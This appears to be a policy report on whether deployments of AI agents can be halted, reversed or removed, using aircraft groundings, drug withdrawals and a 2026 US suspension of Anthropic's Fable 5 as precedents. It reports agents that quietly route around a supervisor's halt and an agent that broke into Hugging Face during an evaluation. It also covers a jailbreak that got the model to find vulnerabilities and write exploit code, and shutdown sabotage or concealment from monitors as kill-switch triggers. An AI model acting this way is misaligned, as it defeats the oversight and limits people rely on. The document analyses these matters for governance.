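# Undoing the deployment of autonomous AI agents: reversibility and precedents from withdrawn technologies

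## What it means to undo a deployment

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it use tools, accounts or machines to carry out a task. A bakery chain, for instance, might use an agent to keep its shops supplied with flour and packaging. Every night the agent reads the stock figures, compares suppliers' prices, places orders and pays invoices from the company's account, without anyone approving each step. The bakery chain is the agent's operator, the organisation or person that runs it for its own purposes. Withdrawal means ending the use of a deployed technology, by whatever means. Whether withdrawing agents could work depends a good deal on what people expect it to achieve.

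A non-agentic predictor is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and takes no actions. If a bakery manager asks whether the shops will run out of flour by Friday, it might answer 80 per cent, and the manager decides whether to order. Such a system can still be very capable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how strongly a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is and what it can do in the world. It gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent and still have no way to act. After withdrawal, a predictor leaves behind decisions that people made using its predictions, while an agent also leaves behind orders, payments and contracts that no person decided on.

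### The Scientist AI proposal

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors want developers to build the predictor first. Their 2025 design, Scientist AI, combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts track their own uncertainty. The design leaves out goals because present training methods may instil the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for results, and staying switched on helps it achieve almost any result. Training a system to continue human-written text may also give it human drives, including self-preservation.

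Bengio and colleagues foresee such a predictor helping scientists with their research, serving as a guardrail that checks the actions agents propose, and later helping to build more capable AI more safely. In an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) described a possible path to safe agents that begins with non-agentic AI.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, formal and clearer account of how an agent would be built on top of the predictor. Any agency goes into explicit scaffolding, meaning ordinary program code that people can inspect, and the predictor acts as a gate. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agentic scaffold that suggests installing a software patch; the predictor then forecasts the likely consequences. The gate compares the predicted harm from acting with that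 from abstaining, in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not). If the predictor put the chance of harm at 1 per cent without the patch and 5 per cent with it, the excess would be about 1.65 in natural logarithms. If the excess is above a threshold fixed beforehand, the system gives no answer and can fall back on something safe.

The 2026 paper contains a proof that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The intuition is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that such patterns are rare to begin with and not rewarded in training. Nobody has yet fully specified the system, and one step, which separates facts from mere claims, exists only as a list of requirements. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate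 misuse, and someone could still build the predictor into an agent.

That last gap matters most here because the step from predictor to agent is short. The 2025 paper describes a loop in which someone asks the predictor what to do to reach a goal, carries out the answer, feeds back what happened, and repeats. Deleting the scaffolding and keeping the predictor may be just as simple, but it would not undo what the agent has already done or remove scaffolding that other people have written around their own copies.

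The proposal puts agents after the predictor, but agents have largely come first. Bengio remarked at Davos that companies were investing heavily in agents by early 2025, and Fortune (2026) quotes him calling the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he granted that people want agents and are building them, and he more modestly proposed using the predictor in the short term to monitor agents that nobody has reason to trust. This raises the question of whether anyone can undo the deployment of agents if it goes wrong.

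### Four senses of "undo"

Suppose the bakery's agent misreads a new catalogue that sells flour by the pallet instead of the sack. It orders far too much and signs a twelve-month contract to get a discount. The finance director notices, cancels the agent's login and blocks its payment card. The last pending order goes through six minutes later, and no more follow. This is a *halt*, which stops further operation but doesn't repair effects or remove copies. If "undo" means only a halt, the company has already undone its deployment.

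*Restoration* means returning affected data, property or systems to their earlier state, and the director has less success here. The company can cancel some orders, but other flour is already in the silos and the contract is binding. The company cannot go back to the old supplier, which the agent dropped in the spring, because that supplier has since sold its capacity to somebody else. The new supplier may offer a partial refund, which is *compensation*, a later action that offsets an effect nobody can exactly reverse.

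*Removal* means taking the system and its copies out of every place where they could run. The director has closed one login, but two franchisees run the same agent from their own accounts, the warehouse made a copy for testing, and the consultant who set everything up kept another. How much the company can do about these other copies depends partly on the underlying model. A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and customers reach it over a network, so the provider can cut them all off. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, so anyone can keep and run a copy.

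Undoing a deployment also involves *replacement*, which means getting the withdrawn system's work done acceptably by other means. The two buyers who knew the suppliers left a year ago, and the shops need the right flour on Thursday. If the remaining staff cannot manage the ordering, the director will probably switch the agent back on two days after it was successfully halted.

A halt can also fail without anyone noticing. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, imagine a delivery company run by several cooperating agents. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a human supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. Over time the checkers learn to keep old routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. The next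 time the supervisor closes a region, new routes are withheld as before, but the vehicles keep going on old ones. No agent has exceeded its permissions, and throughput has gone up.

The example in the research agenda is a thought experiment with no measurements behind it, though the mechanism is easy to believe. The agenda proposes installing and testing a second control before the old one stops working, such as a gate that lets a vehicle leave only with a current permit for its region. It calls a system reversible when a supervisor can withdraw one of its abilities, keep it withdrawn while the agents adapt, and later restart useful work safely. This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word, since learned knowledge and physical consequences may both persist in a system that meets it.

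### Measuring a withdrawal

Each sense of undoing has a matching measure. The bakery's figures below are invented.

| Sense | Measure | The bakery after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Time to halt | 6 minutes from the order to stop to the last purchase |
| Restoration | Harm left behind | €25,000 of an original €90,000, after cancellations and a refund |
| Removal | Share of units or copies removed | 3 of 5 known copies |
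| Replacement | Performance without the system | 70 per cent of orders on time, against 96 per cent with the agent |

All four measures need some care. Time to halt runs from the order to stop until the unwanted effect ends. It excludes any delay in noticing the problem. In Han and Boyle's example, timing only the route planners would show a perfect halt while vehicles were still entering the closed region. Calculating the share of copies removed requires knowing how many there were. A provider can count the accounts that use its hosted model, but nobody has a full list of who holds an open-weight one, so there may be eight copies when only five are known. The figure for harm left behind depends on the date of the count and on what people agree to include. The €25,000, for example, includes nothing for the lost supplier. For performance, the choice of baseline can change the verdict. If the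 two buyers used to get 75 per cent of orders out on time, 70 per cent puts the company almost back where it started and is a failure only in comparison with the agent's performance.

Stopping harm and keeping the work going pull against each other, and Han and Boyle put that tension into a formula. The acceptable interventions, given everything that has happened in the system so far (*h*), are the set

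F(h) = { J : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u }

where J is something an authorised supervisor can actually do, Risk is the worst-case probability of the forbidden effect over a fixed period, and Service is the useful work that continues. The ceiling ε and the floor u are choices, and somebody has to own them, because they settle whose risk and whose service count. Switching everything off satisfies any ceiling on risk and fails any floor above zero. With a floor of 90 per cent of orders on time, the bakery's halt is outside the set. If the set is empty, the supervisor can still stop the system, but only by giving up work that people have declared they need.

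### Collingridge's dilemma

On the day the bakery switched its agent on, going back would have been easy, since the buyers were still at their desks and the old supplier was still delivering. Nobody had a reason to do it. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, made a general problem of this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage that Nordmann (2010) reproduces in *A forensics of wishing*; by the time the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". His example was the motor car. As Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells it, people in 1908 could easily have altered the car's design and use, but could not have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations could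 see the damage plainly and found change hard, because so many other things had come to depend on cars. (This is one form of lock-in, a state in which leaving a technology costs more the longer and more widely people have used it.)

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, so he proposed choosing technologies that stay correctable. He defined a decision as easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage and people can repair it quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that in practice this meant keeping several technical options alive, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and favouring low fixed costs where nobody knows what a correction would cost. Collingridge acknowledged that this flexibility has a cost. The bakery could have kept one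 buyer on the payroll and a small standing order with the old supplier, but it would have paid for both every year to guard against a mistake that might never happen. That money would have bought option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Croy objects that the remedy requires the foresight that the dilemma rules out. To pick the more correctable of two designs, a developer must estimate what monitoring will cost, how much an error will cost and how long the repair will take. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring car exhaust, because nobody knew that it needed monitoring. A totally ignorant developer may as well choose at random, but Croy thinks that developers are only partly ignorant about most technologies, which makes the dilemma weaker than it sounds. The consequences of the electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to forecast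 than those of the motor car in 1908. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, which leaves plenty of room for cases in between.

Collingridge had a partial reply, which was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how the world will treat it. For AI agents this seems about half right. An operator needs no forecast to rehearse a halt before the agent places its first real order, count the copies it runs, or find out whether its staff can do a week's ordering by hand. But it does need one to estimate what harm the agent would leave behind and how much a spare buyer is worth, so Croy's objection still applies to those estimates.

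### One model, one supplier, or agents as a class

How hard a deployment is to undo also depends on how much is being withdrawn. If a developer withdraws one faulty model, the bakery's agent may be running on the previous version by the next morning, and the shops will hardly notice. Withdrawing all of one vendor's models is harder because the bakery has to find another vendor, reconnect its accounts and test everything again, but an agent still does the ordering afterwards. If agents are withdrawn as a class, no vendor's agent is allowed to do the job. The work goes back to people or to conventional software, or perhaps to a buyer assisted by a non-agentic predictor, if a good one exists by then.

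Halting and removing agents both get harder as more parties control them. One company can switch off its own hosted model, but to halt agents as a class, every provider and everyone who holds an open-weight copy would have to act. Han and Boyle point out that when agents span several organisations, no administrator controls every copy or every channel through which the agents act. They leave open which partial restrictions would add up to control of the whole.

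Most of the evidence concerns the withdrawal of single models or suppliers, or their historical equivalents. Regulators ground one type of aircraft while others keep flying, and when a drug leaves the market, doctors can often prescribe a different one. Similarly, a quick and painless withdrawal of one AI model is weak evidence about withdrawing agents in general, because other agents were there to take over the work. The phase-out of CFCs, a whole family of industrial chemicals, is a closer precedent for withdrawing an entire class of technology.

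## Stopping use at once: aircraft groundings and orders to switch off AI models

Aviation has the most practised procedure for halting a technology in daily use. When regulators ground a type of aircraft, several hundred airliners can stop flying within about a day, and the airlines know roughly what will happen next. In June 2026 the US government issued a comparable order against two of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic complied the same day, although much of what makes a grounding orderly was missing.

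### How a grounding works

An airliner needs several certificates before it can carry passengers, and regulators can suspend them. The manufacturer's home country approves the design with a type certificate. The country where an airline registers an aircraft certifies that individual aircraft as airworthy, and the airline needs another certificate to operate. Every aircraft also has a serial number and an entry in a national register, so when officials find a dangerous fault in a design, they can look up how many aircraft have that design and who flies each one.

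In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handles most faults with an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction that describes the unsafe condition, identifies the affected aircraft, and sets out what operators must do and by when. The FAA normally invites comments first but can skip that step in an emergency. If no repair is ready, it can ground the aircraft.

A grounding depends on airlines keeping their own aircraft on the ground, as neither the regulator nor the manufacturer switches them off. Airlines comply because defying the order would risk their operating certificates and insurance, and air traffic controllers would see the flights. Most orders also set a condition for return. Once mechanics have done the listed work and signed for it, the aircraft can fly again without a new debate about whether it is safe. In the worst cases, nobody knows at first what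 work will be needed, and the regulator has to set the condition later.

### The DC-10 and the 737 MAX

On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground. The FAA first ordered inspections, which found that other DC-10s had damage in the pylons that hold the engines to the wings. On 6 June it suspended the DC-10's type certificate, which grounded 138 US aircraft, about half of the world's DC-10s. It also barred foreign DC-10s from US airspace.

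The suspension lasted 37 days. Investigators found that the airline's mechanics had been using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon together, which saved time but could crack the structure. The FAA had to confirm that the design met its certification standards before it lifted the suspension on 13 July. The remedy was mostly a change in maintenance, as airlines had to inspect the pylons on a new schedule and stop using the forklift method.

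European authorities had meanwhile let their own airlines resume flights in June, though not to the United States. In 1981 an American appeals court ruled that the FAA had been wrong to bar them, because a treaty obliged the US to recognise other countries' airworthiness certificates. One regulator's grounding order therefore does not automatically bind other countries, even in aviation.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the harder case because the FAA could have grounded it earlier. A MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A bad reading from a single sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to recognise and counter the problem, and left the aircraft in service while Boeing rewrote the software.

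On 3 December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that if nobody changed the software, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, or roughly one every two or three years. The public learned of this a year later, when a House of Representatives committee released the analysis at a hearing.

The estimate covered several decades and a fleet that would eventually number thousands. Only a few hundred MAXs were flying at the time, so the risk over the next few months was much lower than the headline figure suggests. The FAA judged that pilots who had been warned could manage until the new software arrived. Ninety-seven days after the estimate, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar malfunction and killed 157 people.

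China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing satellite tracking data that linked the two crashes. There were 387 MAX aircraft worldwide. The FAA's order stayed in force for 20 months, until 18 November 2020, when the agency published the conditions for returning the aircraft to service. Airlines had to install software that compares two sensors and lets MCAS act only once per event, with a force that pilots can overcome. They also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots needed new training, some of it in a simulator. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023.

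In November 2018 the FAA already had the aircraft register, the legal power to ground planes and airlines that would comply, but it had not decided to use them. No improvement to the grounding system would have changed that.

### Going back to earlier software

A grounding can be very short if an acceptable earlier version still exists. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from the pilots, injuring several people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent software version. On 28 November it alerted airlines, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive requiring a fix before further passenger flights.

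The order affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family then in service. For most of them the fix was to reload the previous software version, which took two or three hours. Some older aircraft needed new hardware and waited longer. Airlines cancelled some flights over the weekend, and by 1 December Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

The A320 order withdrew a component whose replacement was already available. Airbus had kept the older version, regulators had approved it, and pilots had flown with it. Developers of hosted AI models can similarly return customers to an earlier model if they still run it and the customers' software still works with it. The order is a much weaker precedent for withdrawing something that has no earlier version.

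### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which the company describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public with much heavier safeguards, including classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

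The government's directive arrived three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

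The directive was based on export control law, which governs which goods and technologies may go to foreigners. Under this law, giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive the first known American use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

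The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic suspended both models for all users. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this was because the directive took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Aviation regulators keep a register of the facts that a grounding order depends on, such as an aircraft's model, serial number and operator. The order to Anthropic depended on a fact that its customer accounts didn't reliably contain, so the company could comply only by cutting off many people whom the government had no wish to cut off. On 26 June, before the order was lifted, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which was practical because the list of users was short enough to vet.

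The suspension worked well as a halt because one company controlled the models and could close access itself, whereas grounding an aircraft can depend on hundreds of airlines keeping their planes parked. Greenberg Traurig still advised businesses to look for internal tools, agents and outside vendors that might route requests to the suspended models, perhaps under another name, and for software that switches automatically to the latest model. Such software could have moved a business to Fable 5 within days of its launch without anyone there choosing it.

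#### The government's grounds and Anthropic's objection

The government publicly cited national security as its reason. Much of the detail comes from Anthropic, which had a stake in the dispute. The company said that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities.

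Anthropic objected to the evidence and the procedure. It called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would stop almost every new release by every leading developer, because nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

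In its second account, on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The company said it had since tested a range of other models, and that all of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the shutdown removed very little capability from the world.

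A version of the government's concern was still reasonable. Fable 5 was, in effect, Mythos 5 with filters around it, so a hole in the filters mattered both for what had already got through and for what might get through next. Boeing's first crash similarly gave the FAA evidence about the risk to future flights. But a hole of this kind is only weak evidence of a larger one, and Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of testing before launch had found no universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of dangerous abilities. The public evidence seems to support a warning and a quick repair more than cutting everyone off. The government may have had other evidence, but it would have been hard to weigh because outsiders could not see it.

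#### What had changed by 1 July

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, first on Anthropic's own services and then through the large cloud providers. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, described the technical fix as a single safety filter. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 now passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notified users. The change also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

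Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards. Anthropic reported that they considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That was reassuring about the return to service, but it made it less clear why the original shutdown was needed, since the old safeguards were already considered strong.

The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, faster notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft scale would score how much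 capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it.

A scale like that would have been more useful on 11 June. An airline whose aircraft is grounded can usually read what it must repair, or at least knows that a directive listing the repairs will be published. Anthropic had to negotiate both what was wrong and how to fix it with the body that had issued the order.

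| Case | What stopped | How long | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | 138 US aircraft | 37 days | Design meets certification standards; new inspections and maintenance rules |
| 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | 387 aircraft worldwide | 20 months in the US | Published directive on software, wiring and tests, with new pilot training |
| A320 family, 2025 | About 6,000 aircraft | A few hours' work for most; nearly all finished within four days | Earlier software or new hardware |
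| Fable 5, 2026 | One hosted model, for all users | 19 days | None made public at the start; a new filter and security commitments followed |

The table's comparison of speed is skewed in favour of the AI case, because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days. Few organisations could have rebuilt their work around it in that time, and older models were available to replace it. The case still shows that a government can get a hosted model switched off very quickly when the company complies, even if the company thinks the model is safe.

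The government also had less drastic ways to limit a model. It had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Restricting a launch avoids most of the problems of withdrawal, because customers cannot depend on a model they have never had. Governments can also act as customers, as the Pentagon did when it moved to remove Claude from its own systems.

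### Who may order an AI model withdrawn

The European Union has written such a power into law. Its AI Act defines *recall* as getting an AI system back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. *Withdrawal* is narrower in the Act than in ordinary usage, covering only measures that keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The difference between the two is plain for a car or a toy but nearly disappears for a hosted model, because switching off the service cuts off existing and new customers alike. It matters again for an open-weight model, because the developer can take down the download page but cannot switch off the copies people already have.

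Article 93 of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the Fable 5 order.

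The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. Somewhat oddly, the article requires only that a recall, which is more drastic, meet the general test of being "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may talk to the provider first and can turn the provider's promises into binding commitments, which would give a settlement like Anthropic's a firmer legal footing. There is no emergency timetable. For AI systems that pose a risk, as opposed to the general-purpose models underneath them, national authorities can order a correction, withdrawal or recall within at most 15 working days, which is slow by the standards of aviation regulators.

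#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no equivalent statute, which is partly why the government used export controls in June. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills. The most detailed is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model answering requests, cut off particular users or everyone, and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could then order them to use that ability. Anadolu Agency, in *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, points out that the government would not have its own switch or direct access to the developers' servers.

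The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. That means one of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
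- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The order would have to be proportionate. The developer would carry it out as soon as practicable, warn users where it could, and preserve the model's operating records and weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model). Officials would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The order would stop the model's use without removing it permanently, because keeping the weights lets investigators study what went wrong and allows the service to return.

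The bill would also provide some of the procedure that Anthropic lacked in June. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. If the secretary did not answer, the request would count as refused. The request would not suspend the order. The developer could also appeal the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A developer that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company that just met the bill's threshold of $500 million a year in revenue from the technology would earn about $1.4 million a day from it, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times that amount.

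The bill might not have authorised the Fable 5 order. Tricking a model into finding software flaws is misuse, but that alone does not obviously meet any of the four descriptions, and nobody had reported large-scale harm. The revenue test could also have excluded the model, because it counts what the company earned from the technology in the previous calendar year, and a model launched in June 2026 had earned nothing in 2025. If applied to each model separately, the test would exclude the newest systems, which are often the ones people know least about. Homeland Security could fix this when it writes the detailed definitions, for example by counting a family of models together.

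Lieu and Moran's bill has a similar gap around testing. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the breach began during an internal evaluation with a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. One could argue that the incident was no longer a test once the agent was inside another company's computers, since the bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But that argument would not change the fact that the model was unreleased, and it is a weak basis for an emergency power.

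As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be better placed to push for it in the new Congress, because House Democrats won a majority in November and have elected him chair of their caucus.

#### The emergency-button bill and its rivals

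Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced model sold in the US to have a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it, as Anews reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

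Paul told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry on the Senate floor in a day, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy thought Republican senators did not want to do anything. The Senate never voted on the merits, so the episode is better evidence of how hard it is to act quickly than of how many senators oppose a kill switch.

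Letting a developer decide whether to switch off its own model has a serious weakness, because the developer loses revenue when the model stops. The arrangement may reassure people who distrust the government, and the developer usually knows its model best and can act fastest. But Boeing had the most detailed knowledge of the MAX, and few people would conclude that Boeing alone should have decided whether it flew.

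The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could therefore act before an incident. Under the Kill Switch Act, a credible risk helps determine what controls developers must maintain, but officials could issue an emergency order only after an incident. Some of the listed incidents, such as concealment, need not hurt anyone. The December 2018 estimate for the MAX was a forecast of risk, so a power that covers forecasts is worth having, although officials would still have to believe the forecast and act on it.

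The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* also describes a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. None of these proposals had become law.

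### Would a shutdown disrupt essential services?

Paul's objection to the emergency button was partly about applications built on AI models. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised a similar worry about businesses whose work would stop if a model were switched off.

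This complaint has little force against the House bill if it is about who must install a switch, because a hospital or a small software company would fall far below the $500 million revenue threshold. But the prescription software may still stop working if it relies on a large model that the government has ordered to be switched off.

The cases so far are only mildly reassuring. Southwest Airlines, the largest American operator of the MAX, had 34 in a fleet of about 750 when the grounding began, so most of its flights could continue. Most A320s needed only a few hours in a hangar. Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's model. But each of these halts stopped a single product, and people who worry about a shutdown usually imagine something much larger.

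Aviation's one example of halting a whole class of aircraft came on 11 September 2001, when the FAA ordered every civil aircraft over the United States to land. About 4,500 landed within a few hours, and airliners began flying again two days later. By the end of the month Congress had approved up to $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees for the airlines, although much of their loss came from passengers' fear of flying. The halt was tolerable partly because it was short and because police and medical flights could get exemptions.

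An exemption for essential work would be harder to arrange for AI agents than for aircraft. An air traffic controller can tell a medical helicopter from an airliner, but a model provider sees an account sending requests, and that account may belong to a software company that serves both hospitals and hairdressers. In June Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and sorting them by how badly they need the service would probably be no easier unless customers had declared their need beforehand.

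The Kill Switch Act addresses the problem with milder measures. When Homeland Security writes its rules, it must consider a graduated scheme in which a developer might slow a model down, disable one ability, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version before shutting anything off. It must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. These steps might satisfy both limits in Han and Boyle's formula. For instance, an agent that has started attacking other companies' computers might lose its internet access while the same model goes on summarising medical records.

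That seems a good answer for faults confined to one ability or version, but a much weaker one if the earlier version has the same fault or officials cannot tell which ability is dangerous. A total shutdown then remains the safe choice, and how much disruption it causes depends on what operators have prepared. The bill provides for a backup only on the developer's side and would not require an ordinary hospital to keep its own. Hospitals already face the same problem when a supplier has a long outage, so they have good reason to keep a fallback whether or not Congress passes a kill-switch law.

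## Noticing harm in time: drug withdrawals and AI incident reporting

Regulators can ground an aircraft or order an AI model switched off only after someone has noticed a danger and identified its source. A plane crash is hard to miss, and investigators know within hours which type of aircraft was involved. Harm from medicines is much easier to overlook, because it often looks like ordinary illness and the people taking them were usually already ill. AI agents can cause both conspicuous and easily overlooked harm, and in 2026 even the conspicuous harm often went unnoticed for months.

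### How drug surveillance works

Before a drug goes on sale, its manufacturer tests it in trials, usually on a few thousand people. Trials of this size often miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case.

After approving a drug, regulators rely mainly on spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in when they suspect that the drug has hurt someone. Analysts compare the number of reports with the background rate, which is how often the same illness occurs in similar people who don't take the drug. If they don't know how many people take it, they can check whether one illness makes up an unusually large share of that drug's reports. Researchers can then test a suspicion against patient records or in a new trial.

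*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) explains that regulators have several options short of withdrawal. They can add a warning to the label, list patients who should not take the drug, or write to doctors directly. A manufacturer can also change the formulation, as one did with an opioid painkiller that people were crushing to abuse. In the most serious cases, the regulator revokes the licence or the company stops selling the drug, and a recall brings back the stock that pharmacies still hold.

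Noticing harm in time depends mostly on people reporting it, and they seldom do. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of serious reactions go unreported. It adds that spontaneous reports are a poor way to detect delayed harms and harms that are already common in the population.

### Why a common harm is harder to attribute

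Suppose that 100,000 people take a new painkiller for a year. (The figures are invented.) Without the drug, about one of them would suffer sudden liver failure every ten years. The drug causes two cases that year. If it were harmless, the chance of seeing two or more cases in a year would be about 1 in 200. A specialist who sees even one such patient will probably ask what they have been taking.

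Now suppose that 800 of the same people would have had a heart attack anyway, and that the drug doubles the number to 1,600. The drug has caused 400 times as many heart attacks as liver failures, but each one looks like any other heart attack. A doctor with 20 patients on the drug would expect a heart attack among them about every three years instead of every six, a difference too small to notice. If doctors reported one heart attack in ten, the regulator would receive 160 reports, far fewer than the 800 heart attacks expected without the drug. The increase is obvious only to someone who counts every heart attack among the users and compares the total with that of a similar group not taking the drug.

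### Vioxx

Merck sold the arthritis drug rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004, and more than 80 million people took it. It was attractive because it was easier on the stomach than older painkillers.

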